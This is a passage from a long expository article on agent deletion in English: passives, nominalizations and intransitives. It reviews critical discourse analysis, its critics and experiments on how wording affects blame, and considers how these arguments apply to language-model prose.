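# Nominalization, agent deletion and passive voice in the prose of instruction-tuned language models

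## How a sentence can report an act without saying who did it

Agent deletion is any wording that reports an action without saying in the same clause who did it. English speakers do this constantly and in several ways. A manager writes "the night staff was cut", a spokesman concedes that "mistakes happened", and an editor runs the headline "Attack on Protestors". This is usually harmless, because often nobody cares who acted. But when the act hurt someone, readers who can't tell who did it may not know whom to blame. Linguists have argued since the 1970s about how much the wording itself contributes to this difficulty.

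Language models use more nominalizations than human writers do. These are nouns, such as "reduction", that come from verbs, such as "reduce". *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that found this difference. However, language models do not make heavier use of every construction that lets a writer leave out the agent.

Such studies often distinguish base models from instruction-tuned models. Developers train a base model only to continue text, which it does by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. In the experiment *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), base models had to keep writing with no task, and some of their output decayed into website footers and translation tables. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and give preferred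 answers. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) mention two common methods for this further training, rewarding answers people like and rewarding answers a program can check. They also compare base and tuned versions of the same models, Llama and Olmo, which helps to show what the later training changed.

### Agents, subjects and the passive

A clause is roughly a verb plus the words needed to make a complete statement. When the verb describes an action, the agent is the person or body that performs it, and the affected party is the person or thing it is done to. Agent and affected party are roles in the event, while subject and object are positions in the clause, and English lets a writer move the roles between positions.

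The linguist Geoffrey Pullum (2014), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, compares the active clause "A journalist photographed Marie" with the passive clause "Marie was photographed by a journalist". In the active clause, the agent is the subject and the affected party is the object. In the passive clause, Marie is the subject and the journalist appears in a phrase that begins with "by". The passive verb is a participle ("photographed", "taken", "cut"), usually with a form of "be" before it, but "Marie got photographed" and the headline "28 injured in accidental detonation" are passive without "be".

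A tensed clause needs a subject but seldom needs a "by" phrase. As Pullum points out in Language Log's *The passive in English*, writers can therefore easily leave the agent out of a passive, where it is no longer the subject. For example, "Marie was photographed" is a complete sentence, though it doesn't say who photographed her. A passive clause with no "by" phrase is called an agentless passive (Pullum calls it a "short passive"). About seven or eight in every ten passives in large collections of text are agentless.

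### One decision in six wordings

In an invented case, Helen Marsh, the director of a care home, cuts the night staff from four to two. One night a resident falls and lies unattended for six hours.

Someone who has to write this up can word the cut in at least six ways.

| Form | Wording | Agent of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Active clause | Helen Marsh cut the night staff. | Marsh, as subject |
| Passive with "by" | The night staff was cut by Helen Marsh. | Marsh, in the "by" phrase |
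| Agentless passive | The night staff was cut. | Someone, unnamed |
| Nominalization | the reduction in night staffing | Not stated, perhaps nobody |
| Intransitive | Night staffing fell. | No place for one |
| Abstract subject | Budget pressures forced the cut. | Not stated; "budget pressures" stands where an agent would |

A past-tense active clause tells the reader who acted, what they did, what they did it to, and that it happened in the past. The passive with "by" keeps all of this, and if either clause is true, so is the other. The order differs, and two of the main sources disagree about its effect. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025), a study of how American television news words police killings, treats the end of the clause as a less prominent place, so that "a man was killed by a police officer" already plays down the officer. Pullum thinks the end of the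 clause is an ideal place for emphasis, and that a writer who wants to blame someone can hardly do better than to name them there. How readers respond is a question for experiment.

An agentless passive doesn't name who acted, but according to Pullum it still entails that some unspecified person or circumstance was responsible. Linguists can bring out the implied agent by adding a purpose to the sentence. "The night staff was cut to save money" makes sense because the reader assumes that somebody wanted to save money. "Night staffing fell to save money" is odd because the sentence doesn't imply anyone who could have had that purpose.

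That oddness reflects a difference between leaving an agent unnamed and choosing a verb that has no room for one. "Fell" is intransitive here, so it takes no object, and its subject is the thing that changed. A Canadian open textbook from eCampusOntario contrasts the passive "The ship was sunk by the pirates", which names the agents, with the active "The ship sank", which leaves no way to add them as agents. Moreno-Medina and colleagues make a similar point about "die", which, unlike "kill", requires no killer and need not imply any cause. So "night staffing fell" would be equally true if two carers had resigned and nobody had replaced them. The sentence omits both Marsh and the fact that anyone made a decision, even if the writer adds exact figures ("night staffing fell from four to two").

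"Budget pressures forced the cut" also leaves out the person who made the cut, but it is active and has both a subject and an object, so no obvious gap prompts a reader to ask "by whom?" Its subject is abstract, a non-human noun in the place where the agent would stand. An abstract subject may add something true and useful. Here it gives a reason for the cut, which none of the other five wordings does and which a fair account might well include. But someone decided to take the money from the night shift, and "forced" suggests, without argument, that she had no alternative. The Conversation discusses a published headline with much the same structure, "Israeli fire in new border protest kills 4 Palestinians", in which "Israeli fire" takes the place of the people who fired.

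The resident appears in none of the six. The affected party of "cut" is the night staff, so a writer who wants to connect Marsh's decision with the six hours on the floor needs a second clause. "A resident lay unattended for six hours" has no agent because nobody came. The connection between the two events then depends on how the writer joins the clauses. The same article in The Conversation criticizes a USA Today headline in which Israeli troops "fire on" protesters in the main clause and the deaths follow in a subordinate one, "leaving at least 14 dead". This wording makes the troops the agents of the firing but ties them to the deaths less closely than "killed" would.

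### Why the passive is not the same thing as agent deletion

An active sentence can leave out the agent. People who complain about missing agents usually blame the passive voice, often mistakenly, and Pullum collected published examples of the mistake. A media-monitoring group accused Reuters of using the passive to mask responsibility in the headline "Bus Blows Up in Central Jerusalem". A blogger called "a struggle ensued" passive, quoting the arrest affidavit for George Zimmerman, who had shot the teenager Trayvon Martin. A writer in *The Irish Times* said the same of "mistakes happened". All three are active. Verbs such as "happen", "ensue" and "occur" take the event as their subject, so the writer never has to mention a person.

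Pullum grants that many of these critics had noticed a sentence that leaves out who acted, and were wrong only to call it passive. But some of his examples do say who acted. One newspaper reader objected to the "passive-voice" note that the columnist Maureen Dowd had "failed to attribute a paragraph", a clause that is active and says who failed. Sherry Roberts, who teaches business writing, likens the passive to an outlaw who shoots the sheriff in the back, but her example, "all applications will be reviewed by the committee", is a passive that says who does the reviewing.

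Whether a clause is active or passive does not determine whether it names its agent. An active clause may name its agent ("Marsh cut the night staff") or have none ("night staffing fell"), and the same is true of a passive clause. Counting passives therefore does not measure how often agents are missing, and an editor who tells a writer to avoid the passive may get "night staffing fell", which is further from the facts than the passive sentence it replaced.

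Writers also have innocent reasons for leaving out a "by" phrase. English speakers use the phrase only for something at least as new to the conversation as the subject of the clause. In Pullum's example, "YouTube was bought by it" sounds wrong as a reply to "Have you heard the news about Google?", but "It was bought by Google" is a good answer to a question about YouTube. Similarly, if an account of the care home has been about Marsh for a whole paragraph, "The night staff was cut by her" would be clumsy, and a writer who wants the passive will stop at "cut". Marsh is then missing from the clause but still named in the text. Linguists call such agents backgrounded, and distinguish them from suppressed agents, whom the writer doesn't name anywhere.

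### What else goes when a verb becomes a noun

A nominalization is a noun that comes from a verb or an adjective, as "operation" comes from "operate" and "flexibility" from "flexible". A verb in a full clause needs a subject but a noun doesn't, so a writer who uses a nominalization can easily leave out the agent. A nominalization can still name the agent, though. WALS's *Action Nominal Constructions*, a chapter in an atlas of the world's languages, gives "the enemy's destruction of the city" and "the destruction of the city by the enemy". The care-home report could likewise have "Marsh's reduction of the night staff", which names the agent as plainly as the active clause does.

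Nouns show who did what to whom less reliably than clauses do. "Marsh's dismissal" can mean that Marsh dismissed someone or that the trustees dismissed Marsh. Claire Moore-Cantwell, a linguist whom the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed about the phrase "officer-involved shooting", explains that with the verb "shoot" we tell the shooter from the victim by which is the subject and which is the object. A noun phrase can't include both as smoothly. Changing the phrase to "police shooting" doesn't solve the problem, because the police may have fired the shots or been shot.

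The same noun can also refer to different kinds of thing. Grimm and McNally discuss "examination", which refers to an act with participants in "the examination of the patients took a long time", just an event in "the examination took a long time", and a set of papers in "the examination was on the table". "Reduction" is similarly ambiguous. "The reduction of the night staff" still sounds like something a person carried out, but "the reduction in night staffing" could just as well describe a measured difference with no agent, like a reduction in rainfall.

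Moreno-Medina and colleagues rank the forms by causal clarity, from clearest to least clear: active, passive with "by", nominalization, agentless passive, intransitive. Their standard example of a nominalization, "officer-involved shooting", still mentions an officer, though it leaves the officer's role vague. "The reduction in night staffing" doesn't mention Marsh or entail that anyone acted, so in the care-home case it belongs below the agentless passive "the night staff was cut".

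A nominalization can omit more than the agent. In *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, the social psychologist Michael Billig quotes an inventory by the linguist Roger Fowler, who compared the word "allegations" with the full statement that X has alleged that Y did A. The noun leaves out the participants, the time (because nouns carry no tense), and any sign of how true or desirable the writer takes the claim to be. If the minutes record that "the board discussed the reduction in night staffing", a reader can't tell whether the board was weighing a proposal or reviewing something Marsh had already done. Changing this to "the board discussed Marsh's reduction of the night staff" identifies who acted but leaves the timing unclear. Anyone who knows English can turn "police attack protestors" into "an attack on protestors occurred", but they can't recover the first sentence from the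 second, because the second omits who attacked.

*Nominalisation and Presupposition*, a set of lecture notes from Semioticon, points out that once an action has become a noun, people can count it, classify it and attach adjectives to it, as in "a necessary reduction", "a modest reduction" or "the second reduction in a year". People also begin to take the action for granted, which linguists call presupposition. Billig cites the linguists Michael Halliday and James Martin on this: "you can argue with a clause but you can't argue with a nominal group". Someone who says "Marsh did not cut the night staff" denies that she made the cut, while someone who says "the reduction in night staffing did not cause the delay" denies only a causal link and still treats the reduction as a fact that both sides accept. To dispute the reduction itself, a listener would have to stop the conversation and go back.

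A noun can also serve as the subject of a new verb. Billig's example is "market forces", a name for many people buying and selling, which economists and journalists use as the subject of "dictate" or "forbid". The care-home writer can likewise write "the reduction in night staffing left a resident unattended for six hours", making the act the subject instead of the person who performed it. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found a similar sentence in a real broadcast: "An officer-involved shooting late Thursday night claimed the life of a Monroe man." The subject of "claimed" is the shooting, and the officer appears only in the adjective "officer-involved".

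## The argument that grammar hides responsibility, and its critics

In 1979 four linguists, Roger Fowler, Bob Hodge, Gunther Kress and Tony Trew, argued in *Language and Control* that nominalizations, passives and deleted agents help people in power. George Orwell had already told political writers to avoid the passive in 1946, but the four linguists, often known as the East Anglian group, added a theory. They took from Michael Halliday the idea that speakers choose between grammatical options, and argued that people who write headlines and regulations do not choose at random. *Debating Theoretical Assumptions* (Anna Solin, 1997) quotes their aim of unveiling linguistic practices that serve social inequality and "the concealment of truth". Their work grew into critical discourse analysis, a school of linguistics that studies how wording serves power.

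Trew's contribution is still a standard example. In 1975 police in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where a white minority governed, opened fire on demonstrators and killed some of them. According to Theo van Leeuwen, in *The representation of social actors*, Trew showed that *The Times* and the *Rhodesian Herald* left the police out of accounts of the "riots" in which they had done the killing. Trew explained this by the interest the papers and their readers had in justifying white rule in Africa. To justify it, he wrote, they had to keep presenting the white governments as promoters of law and order, and never as responsible for conflict. The example is strong because we know that the police fired without having to infer it from the newspapers' wording.

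The group found the same thing in more routine documents. They wrote that the passive in a university's rules for applicants permits "a discreet silence about who if anyone might refuse to admit the applicant". They also thought that officials and scientists who coin technical nouns gain control over people who don't know the terms.

In *Language in the News* (1991), Fowler recalled that he and his colleagues had called nominalization "inherently potentially mystificatory". The phrase is an awkward compromise. If a form is only potentially misleading, somebody has to show when it does mislead. Hodge and Kress left less room for exceptions. They treated some sentences as plain records of events and others as transformed versions. According to Ruth Breeze's *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* (2011), they held that transformed sentences "always involve suppression and/or distortion".

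That stronger claim has not held up well. Henry Widdowson, an applied linguist and the school's most persistent critic, pointed out that every sentence in Noam Chomsky's model of grammar is a transformed one, so the model can't be used to separate sentences that hide responsibility from those that don't. People also don't seem to turn passives back into actives to understand them. Breeze cites a 1972 experiment by Olson and Filby, which found that people understood active sentences faster when they had viewed the event from the actor's side, and passives faster when they had viewed it from the side of whoever the action affected. This is evidence against treating a passive as a distorted active. A narrower complaint remains, that the writer could have included the agent and didn't.

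### Five premises

None of these linguists set the argument out step by step, but for a report of some harm it comes to this:

1. The writer could have named the agent.
2. The form the writer chose leaves the agent out.
3. Readers do not put the agent back.
4. They therefore assign the agent less responsibility.
5. The pattern favours the people left out.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

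A writer can name the agent only if they know who it was and are free to say so. In the care-home case, Helen Marsh's deputy, who could have named her, might write "the night staff was cut", but so might a neighbour who had only noticed fewer cars outside at night. An analyst therefore needs other evidence, such as the notes the writer worked from or another account by the same person that names Marsh.

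An analyst can show from the text alone that the wording leaves out the agent, but has to decide how much of the text to read, because an agent missing from one clause may be named in the next.

To find out whether other readers put the agent back, researchers have to give people the report and ask them who cut the staff. If people can't answer, that doesn't show that they blame Marsh less. A reader who doesn't know who runs the home may still blame "the management" harshly, and one who knows that Marsh made the cut may be more forgiving after reading that "night staffing fell", which sounds like something that just happens to care homes. Blame therefore needs a separate test, in which different people read different wordings of the same event and then say how responsible they think the agent is.

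An analyst can't use one suspicious headline to show that the pattern favours the people it leaves out, because that claim is about many texts. The analyst needs a comparison, for example between newspapers with different loyalties that report the same protest, or between one newspaper's reports of killings by the police and its reports of killings by other people. Some of this evidence exists. According to *Event-construal in press reports of violence in political protests*, researchers who followed Fowler and Trew found that newspapers differed systematically in the grammar they used to report civil disorder, and the differences seemed to fit each newspaper's politics.

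But people often assert the pattern without making the comparison. Radley Balko's *Washington Post* article on "the curious grammar of police shootings" quotes a report that uses the active voice for a shooting by a suspect, and implies that police switch to the passive for shootings by officers. Language Log's *Officer-involved passives* objects that the article never shows this switch. In the 1990s, the linguist Michael Stubbs made the same complaint more generally, arguing that analysts should compare texts with one another and with large collections of ordinary writing, and look at clusters of features instead of one or two favourites. Without such a baseline, an analyst who finds ten agentless passives in a police statement can't tell whether that is more than usual.

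### Starting from people instead of grammatical forms

Van Leeuwen agreed with critical analysts that it matters whom a text leaves out, but he thought they looked for omissions in too few places. An analyst who starts from the passive or the nominalization finds the omissions that those two forms produce and may overlook the rest. Van Leeuwen starts from the people who took part in the event, whom he calls social actors. He asks whether the text includes them and in what role, and only then looks at the grammar.

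His reason is that grammatical roles don't always match social roles. In one of his examples, people of Asian descent received "a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours and co-workers". The subject of "received" is the group that was snubbed, and the people who snubbed them come after "from". A possessive can also identify an actor, as in "our intake of migrants".

Writers can also leave actors out in ways that a count of passives and nominalizations would miss. A writer can say "To maintain this policy is hard" without saying who maintains it, or mention "legitimate fears" without saying who judged them legitimate. In "The door of the playhouse opened and the teacher looked in", the teacher presumably opened the door, though it might have been the wind. Van Leeuwen applies the same approach to pictures. A film can show the faces of a bomber's crew, while a map of the same raid may show only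 large arrows.

The distinction between suppressed and backgrounded agents is van Leeuwen's. He draws most of his examples from "Our Race Odyssey", a feature about immigration that the *Sydney Morning Herald* published in May 1990. The feature cites surveys of public opinion but suppresses the agents by never identifying who conducted them, so a reader who doubts the results has one less way to challenge them. Van Leeuwen thinks readers can identify a backgrounded agent with reasonable, though never total, certainty. The premise that readers don't put the agent back is therefore much more plausible for suppressed agents than for backgrounded ones. An analyst who counts agentless clauses one at a time will mix the two.

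Van Leeuwen also describes a more radical exclusion, in which the writer leaves out the action along with the people. He found that fathers were entirely missing from texts for teachers about starting school, but appeared in many children's stories on the subject. No sentence in the teachers' texts shows that a father has been left out. Similarly, a report on the resident's fall that never mentioned the staff cut would contain no agent deletion, since the writer would not have reported the action. A reader would have to compare the report with a fuller account to notice the omission.

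His results also complicate the claim that omission favours those left out. The article's writer backgrounded migrants in 17 percent of cases when discussing racism abroad, and in 36 percent when discussing Australian policy. It is hard to see how this helped the migrants. The writer also suppressed the people who call such fears about immigration racist, so readers never learn who they are or hear their side. Other omissions do protect someone. For example, readers don't learn exactly who in Peru insulted people of Asian descent or turned them away from restaurants. Since the same grammar can spare people blame or deprive them of a voice, an analyst has to know what the omitted person did to tell which it is doing.

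An analyst also can't always tell why a writer left someone out. Van Leeuwen accepts that some omissions are innocent, because readers already know the detail or don't need it. The article refers to "stopping immigration" without mentioning anyone who does the stopping. He suggests that readers may already know who that is, or that a fuller description might make them feel sorry for the people stopped, but he doesn't decide between the two explanations.

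### Billig's complaint about the critics' own prose

In 2008 the journal *Discourse & Society* published Billig's article on how critical analysts write, with replies by three of them. Billig complained that they constantly use the forms they warn against. For example, he quotes Schroder, who writes that transformations, "particularly those labelled 'passivization' and 'nominalization', can be considered ideologically problematic". Schroder leaves out who labels them and who considers them problematic. Norman Fairclough, one of the school's leading figures, wrote that both forms "allow the agent of a clause to be deleted", which is itself a passive without an agent.

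Billig was not just scoring a point about style. He thought that the noun "nominalization" had let analysts avoid explaining what they meant by it. They define it as a process that turns verbs into nouns, but don't say who does this or when. He separates five things that the word could mean:

- the rules by which speakers of a language can turn verbs into nouns;
- the history by which "refer" gave English the word "reference";
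- a mental act, in which a writer thinks in full clauses and then converts them;
- a change between texts, when one writer uses a full clause and a second repeats the content with a noun;
- a change within a text, when a writer describes an action in a clause and afterwards refers to it by a noun.

Fowler and his colleagues had denied that they were describing a mental act. Discussing a rule that used the noun "responsibility" instead of "be responsible for", they added that they weren't suggesting its author had gone through the changes in sequence, since any dictionary lists the noun. That is sensible, but then it's unclear what happened to the verb. In many of these analyses, only the analyst ever wrote the full clause, inventing it for comparison.

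The argument assumes that the writer could have named the agent. If a second writer changes "Marsh cut the night staff" to "the reduction in night staffing", comparing the two versions shows that the second writer could have named Marsh but left her out. If a writer names Marsh first and uses the nominalization later, the text has only backgrounded her. If there is neither an earlier version nor an earlier mention of the agent, the analyst needs other evidence that the writer knew who acted.

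Fairclough opens his reply to Billig by joking about whether he should use metaphors, since people also use them to manipulate one another. He agrees that analysts should write more carefully. But he argues that they write for different readers, and that while a book for the public needs less jargon, developing theory requires abstraction and technical terms.

He is right that a field needs some technical nouns. Researchers who want to know whether language models use more nominalizations than people do need a name for what they count. But Billig's better point was that analysts use "nominalization" for several different things, and specialist readers have more reason than anyone to want those kept apart. Researchers can solve much of the problem by using the word only for a kind of noun, and never for the process of turning a verb into one. They would then suggest that someone removed a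 person from a clause only when they can produce the clause.

Teun van Dijk, another leading critical analyst, suggested that the problem lay in particular cases of abuse. Billig (2008), who reports this in his rejoinder, thinks the problem is wider. On the question of responsibility, van Dijk seems to have the better case. Fairclough's "to be deleted" leaves out only writers in general, so it hides no one who is to blame for harm. If a care home used the same construction in its report on a resident's fall, the omission could matter a great deal. Billig's examples are good evidence that able writers leave out agents by habit, but rather poor evidence that doing so always causes harm.

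Billig's criticism about precision still stands, though, and he later repeated it for a general audience. In *Social science's usage is preventing the discipline speaking truth unto power* (2013), he accepts that natural scientists need new nouns for the genes and planets they discover. But social scientists mostly describe what people do, and he thinks a clause with an active verb usually gives more information about that.

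Billig did not think he had refuted Fowler. A person who breaks a rule may still be right to recommend it, and Billig conceded that readers could find passives in his own article. If anything, analysts who write this way while warning others against it show how easily a writer can do so without intending to conceal anything.

### Analysts and other readers

Widdowson's objection is more damaging, because it concerns the argument's premises about readers. He accuses critical analysts of finding in a text what they already believe, choosing texts that will confirm it, and ignoring the difference between an analyst's reading and an ordinary person's. In Fairclough's work, he wrote, "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". In *Whorf's children*, Stubbs (1997) quotes a jibe that such analysts look for something in the wrong place, fail to find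 it, and then suggest that someone is hiding it.

Stubbs himself objects that the reasoning is circular. An analyst notices agentless passives in a newspaper, concludes that its readers think of police violence as something that merely occurs, and offers the passives as evidence. Stubbs says researchers need independent evidence of what readers believe. Breeze doubts that they can get it without language, since people mostly express their beliefs in words. But the evidence can be verbal as long as it doesn't come from the newspaper's text, so researchers can test the claim by asking readers "Who was responsible?"

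Another difficulty, according to Breeze, is that critical analysts often present a text's ideological meaning as so deeply buried that it takes an expert to bring it out, yet suppose that it easily reaches and influences ordinary readers. Both can be true, since an omission may affect readers because they don't notice it. But an analyst's skill at finding an omission is not evidence that it affects readers.

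The applied linguist Kieran O'Halloran developed this into a book, *Critical Discourse Analysis and Language Cognition* (2003), which draws on research into how people read. An analyst goes over a short text slowly, looking for what it leaves out, while most people read the news quickly for the gist. So the analyst may credit them with inferences they never make, or worry about meanings they never take in.

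Readers may also know more than the analyst assumes. Jef Verschueren, who shares much of Fairclough's social theory, made this point about Fairclough's claim that nominalizations in news reports blur who was responsible. People who have followed a story through many issues of a newspaper may already know who was responsible when they reach the nominalization. If so, they supply the agent from memory, which an analyst who studies one article in isolation can't see.

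Fairclough gave an early answer to such criticism in *Language and Power* (1989), where he argued that analysts can only learn how people interpret a text by interpreting it themselves. Like all readers, they draw on their own knowledge, values and assumptions, which he calls "members' resources", and they differ from other readers mainly in being self-conscious about it. Haig firmly supports Fairclough but finds this answer inadequate in *Some Observations on the Critique of Critical Discourse Analysis*. He discusses an advertisement in *The Big Issue*, a British magazine that homeless people sell, and says a trained linguist with critical views is unlikely to bring the same assumptions to it as the average buyer, so it would be better to survey the buyers. He calls the neglect of the audience the school's most unjustifiable weakness.

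By 1996 both founders had accepted some of the criticism. Fowler wrote that "major problems" remained, and that critical linguists had relied on intuitions they assumed writers and readers shared. He called for full descriptions of the context. Solin replies that analysts will describe a context differently, so they will disagree about the context instead. Fairclough distinguished interpreting a text from explaining it, which means connecting people's interpretations to the society they live in. Analysts must first find out what those interpretations are, and Fairclough agreed that they needed audience research and did not yet have it.

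Other defenders criticised Widdowson himself. Beaugrande, in *Widdowsons book analysed*, complains that he dismisses other people's methods and never supplies a full one of his own. Breeze notes that Widdowson can't prove that analysts choose their examples as arbitrarily as he alleges, and that his criticism fits the early British work better than what came after it. These complaints are reasonable, but they provide no evidence from actual readers. Hart, in *Event-frames affect blame assignment and perception of aggression in discourse*, accepts that the field has lacked experiments and sets out to add them. That is the right response, since without experiments the claims about what readers infer and whom they blame are only hypotheses, however good the textual analysis.

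### Does the argument need a writer with intentions?

As an undergraduate, Solin began a study of chemical companies' magazines with a note asking how the companies "try to hide the truth". She later quoted the note and criticized herself for assuming an intention to conceal before she started. She now argues that analysts can't infer either such an intention or an effect from an agentless passive or a nominalization.

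None of the five premises mentions an intention, though. Fowler and his colleagues expressly declined to describe what writers were thinking. Trew explained the newspapers' pattern by interests, and a pattern can serve someone's interests even if no journalist meant it to. A subeditor might cut "by police" just to fit a column. If subeditors cut the agent more often when the police did the killing, the police benefit. We need to know a journalist's intentions to accuse them of a cover-up, but not to find out whether readers blame the police less.

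This makes the argument easier to apply to language models than one might expect. Nobody has to settle whether a model wants anything.

For language models, the premise that the writer could have named the agent needs rewording to say that the agent's identity was available to the model. If a user's notes say only that "the night staff was cut", a model that says who cut it has probably invented the agent. If the notes say that Marsh cut the night staff and the draft never mentions her, the model has omitted her. Researchers can check this more easily than with a human writer, since they can see everything in the request and run it again to see whether other drafts include her. Well-known events are an exception, because the model may have learned the agent's name in training.

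The premise that the wording leaves out the agent concerns only the text, so it holds whoever wrote it. The two premises about readers also hold, because readers see the same words either way. Knowing that a model wrote the report might still affect how they read it. When a spokesman writes that "mistakes happened", a suspicious reader wonders whom he is protecting. The same reader has less reason to suspect a model of protecting itself, and so may not ask who made the mistakes. To test this guess, researchers would have to give people identical reports and vary only the stated author.

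The premise that the pattern favours the people left out changes most when the argument is applied to language models. Trew's explanation, that newspapers needed to justify white rule to their subscribers, does not apply to models in its original form. But the pattern could still exist, and researchers could look for it by changing who did the harm in otherwise identical requests. If a model left directors out of its reports more often than night carers, directors would benefit whatever the cause, which might simply be that the model had learned from reports in which people did the same. Even a model that left everyone out equally often would mostly spare managers if their decisions caused the harm in most incident reports.

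People with intentions are usually involved as well. Billig insists that the problem is how people use language, not language itself. A press officer who asks a model for a statement about the fall that "avoids assigning blame", and then publishes it, has chosen to leave Marsh out, even if she wrote none of it.

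## What readers infer when the agent is missing

The argument that grammar hides responsibility assumes that readers don't work out who the missing agent was and therefore blame that agent less. The experimental evidence is stronger for reduced blame than for failure to identify the agent, so the reduced blame may have another cause.

### Readers supply a someone

In the 1970s, memory experiments led psychologists to think that readers infer a great deal from a text. By the early 1990s, some thought that readers routinely infer very little, perhaps only what comes easily and what they need to connect one sentence to the next. In *Implicit Argument Inferences in On-Line Comprehension*, Mauner, Tanenhaus and Carlson (1992) asked whether readers supply the unstated agent of a passive.

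One experiment was based on a linguists' test that adds a purpose to a sentence. "The ship was sunk to collect a settlement from the insurance company" makes sense, while "The ship sank to collect a settlement" doesn't.

Twenty-six students at the University of Rochester read 20 sentences like these, half of them passive and half intransitive, mixed with 36 unrelated ones. Each sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time, and the students pressed "Yes" to see the next word as long as the sentence made sense, and "No" when it stopped making sense. They pressed "No" more often for the intransitives, and the difference began at "collect", about the earliest point where anyone could notice a problem.

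Readers might have inferred an agent as soon as they read "was sunk", or only when they reached "to collect", which requires one. To find out which, the researchers tested 40 students and added versions that named the agent, such as "The ship was sunk by one of its owners to collect a settlement". If readers inferred an agent only at "to collect", they should have slowed down there when the sentence didn't name one. They didn't slow down, which suggests they had already inferred an agent at "was sunk".

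The same three researchers reported four experiments in *Implicit Arguments in Sentence Processing* (1995), and again found that purposes were no harder to understand after an agentless passive than after a clause that named the agent. They also found that intransitive verbs caused trouble only when the subject was something unlikely to have intentions, so "the diver sank to look at the wreck" would presumably be easy to understand.

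It was unclear whether readers got the agent from the verb or from general knowledge, such as knowing that insurance money goes to people rather than ships. *Linguistic vs. Conceptual Sources of Implicit Agents in Sentence Comprehension* tested this with verbs such as "sell", which imply a seller even in an intransitive clause like "the house sold quickly". Readers were equally accurate at spotting a later clause that contradicted the existence of a seller, whether the first clause was passive or intransitive. But *Lexical encoding of event participant information* (1999) concluded from reading times and eye movements that readers get the implied agent of a passive from the verb, as soon as they recognize the verb.

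The results so far count against the view that an agentless passive makes an act look like an accident. But readers can infer from the verb only that someone acted, not who it was. "The night staff was cut to save money" makes equal sense whether Marsh, the trustees or an accountant at head office made the cut, and a reader could pass every test above without knowing which.

Mauner and colleagues also argued that the unstated agent of a passive doesn't refer back to someone mentioned earlier, though some other unstated participants do. When we read "The United Fund asked John for a contribution. John donated five dollars", we take the unstated recipient to be the United Fund because the gap in the second sentence refers back to the first. In a 1989 experiment, MacDonald had looked for signs that agentless passives bring an earlier-mentioned agent back to mind and found no reliable ones, which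 Mauner and colleagues thought unsurprising. So if a report names Marsh on page one and says on page three that "the night staff was cut", the grammar of the second sentence doesn't identify her as the person who cut it. Readers may still infer that she did, but they have to rely on the subject matter or on what they remember.

### Working out who it was

In a doctoral thesis, *Nominalizations, agentless passives and social actor mystification*, Lingle (2018) tested whether readers can identify missing agents. Lingle took newspaper editorials about the Greek financial crisis, used nominalizations and agentless passives to remove some of the people and organizations, and asked volunteers to say who was missing. Billig's complaint about invented clauses doesn't apply here, because the fuller clauses came from the original editorials and contained the right answers.

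The volunteers identified the missing actors correctly in most cases. Their accuracy seemed to depend on the rest of the text and on what they already knew, broadly as O'Halloran's account of ordinary readers predicts. Lingle concluded that analysts who don't allow for these inferences may overestimate how much the wording hides.

That seems right for editorials about a famous crisis, whose readers had probably seen the same governments and lenders in the news for years. Few readers of a report on a care home know who runs it, let alone who sets its rotas. Also, someone asked "who did this?" will look for an answer, while someone skimming a report may not wonder. Lingle's result shows that readers can often identify the missing agent, but not that they do so unprompted.

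### Blame for accidents

The best-known experiments on blame are in *How much for a transitive?* (2010), where Fausey and Boroditsky told 236 Stanford students about a Mrs. Smith, who stands up after dinner in a restaurant and starts a fire. Half read that "she had ignited the napkin", "toppled the candle" and "overturned the table". The other half read that "the napkin had ignited", "the candle toppled" and "the table overturned". The stories were otherwise almost identical.

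The students who read the agentive version, with Mrs. Smith as the subject of these verbs, rated her blame at 4.83 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others rated it at 4.01. The first group thought she should pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, and the second group thought she should pay $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

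In a second study, the researchers tested whether the wording affected the fine only by affecting blame. They told 179 students how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith, on a scale from 0 to 8. The students asked for $426 on average when the panel gave her a 1 and $974 when it gave her a 7, but those who read the agentive version still asked for $153 more than the others.

In the third study, 589 online participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. They read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some also watched a video of it, before or after reading. On average, Timberlake got 39 percent of the blame with the agentive wording and 30 percent without it. The average fine was $88,818 with the agentive wording and $57,989 without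 it, although most participants answered zero. Watching the video made no detectable difference to the effect. Nearly everyone had already heard of the incident, and this apparently made no detectable difference either.

These results compare two active constructions, "she toppled the candle" and "the candle toppled", as Fausey and Boroditsky are careful to say, although the results are often cited in discussions of the passive. Both versions name Mrs. Smith and place her next to the table when the fire starts, so readers know whom to judge. The second version only backgrounds her, in van Leeuwen's terms, but its readers still judge her less harshly.

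Readers may have had a good reason to charge Mrs. Smith less after reading "the candle toppled", which leaves some doubt about whether she knocked it over. The video study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, since people who had watched the video could see what Timberlake's hand did. The explanation would apply very well to "night staffing fell".

The finding has held up reasonably well in English, but how far it extends to other languages is unclear. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both napkin studies with the original materials and a large sample of Americans, and got the original results. With Croatian students reading in Croatian, the first study showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine, and the second also showed no effect on the fine. In a conference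 poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) also found that the wording affected blame and liability among American undergraduates.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77 percent of cases that contained "burned it" and 57 percent of those that contained "it burned". In trials for killing, the figures were 65 percent for "killed" and 56 percent for "died". But, as the researchers point out, witnesses may have said "burned it" more often when the defendant had obviously burned it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched a damaging event and described it with agentive verbs tended to make the person pay more. They were more likely to use such verbs if they thought the damage was intentional,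 so some had probably judged the person before they chose a verb.

### Passives in accounts of violence against women

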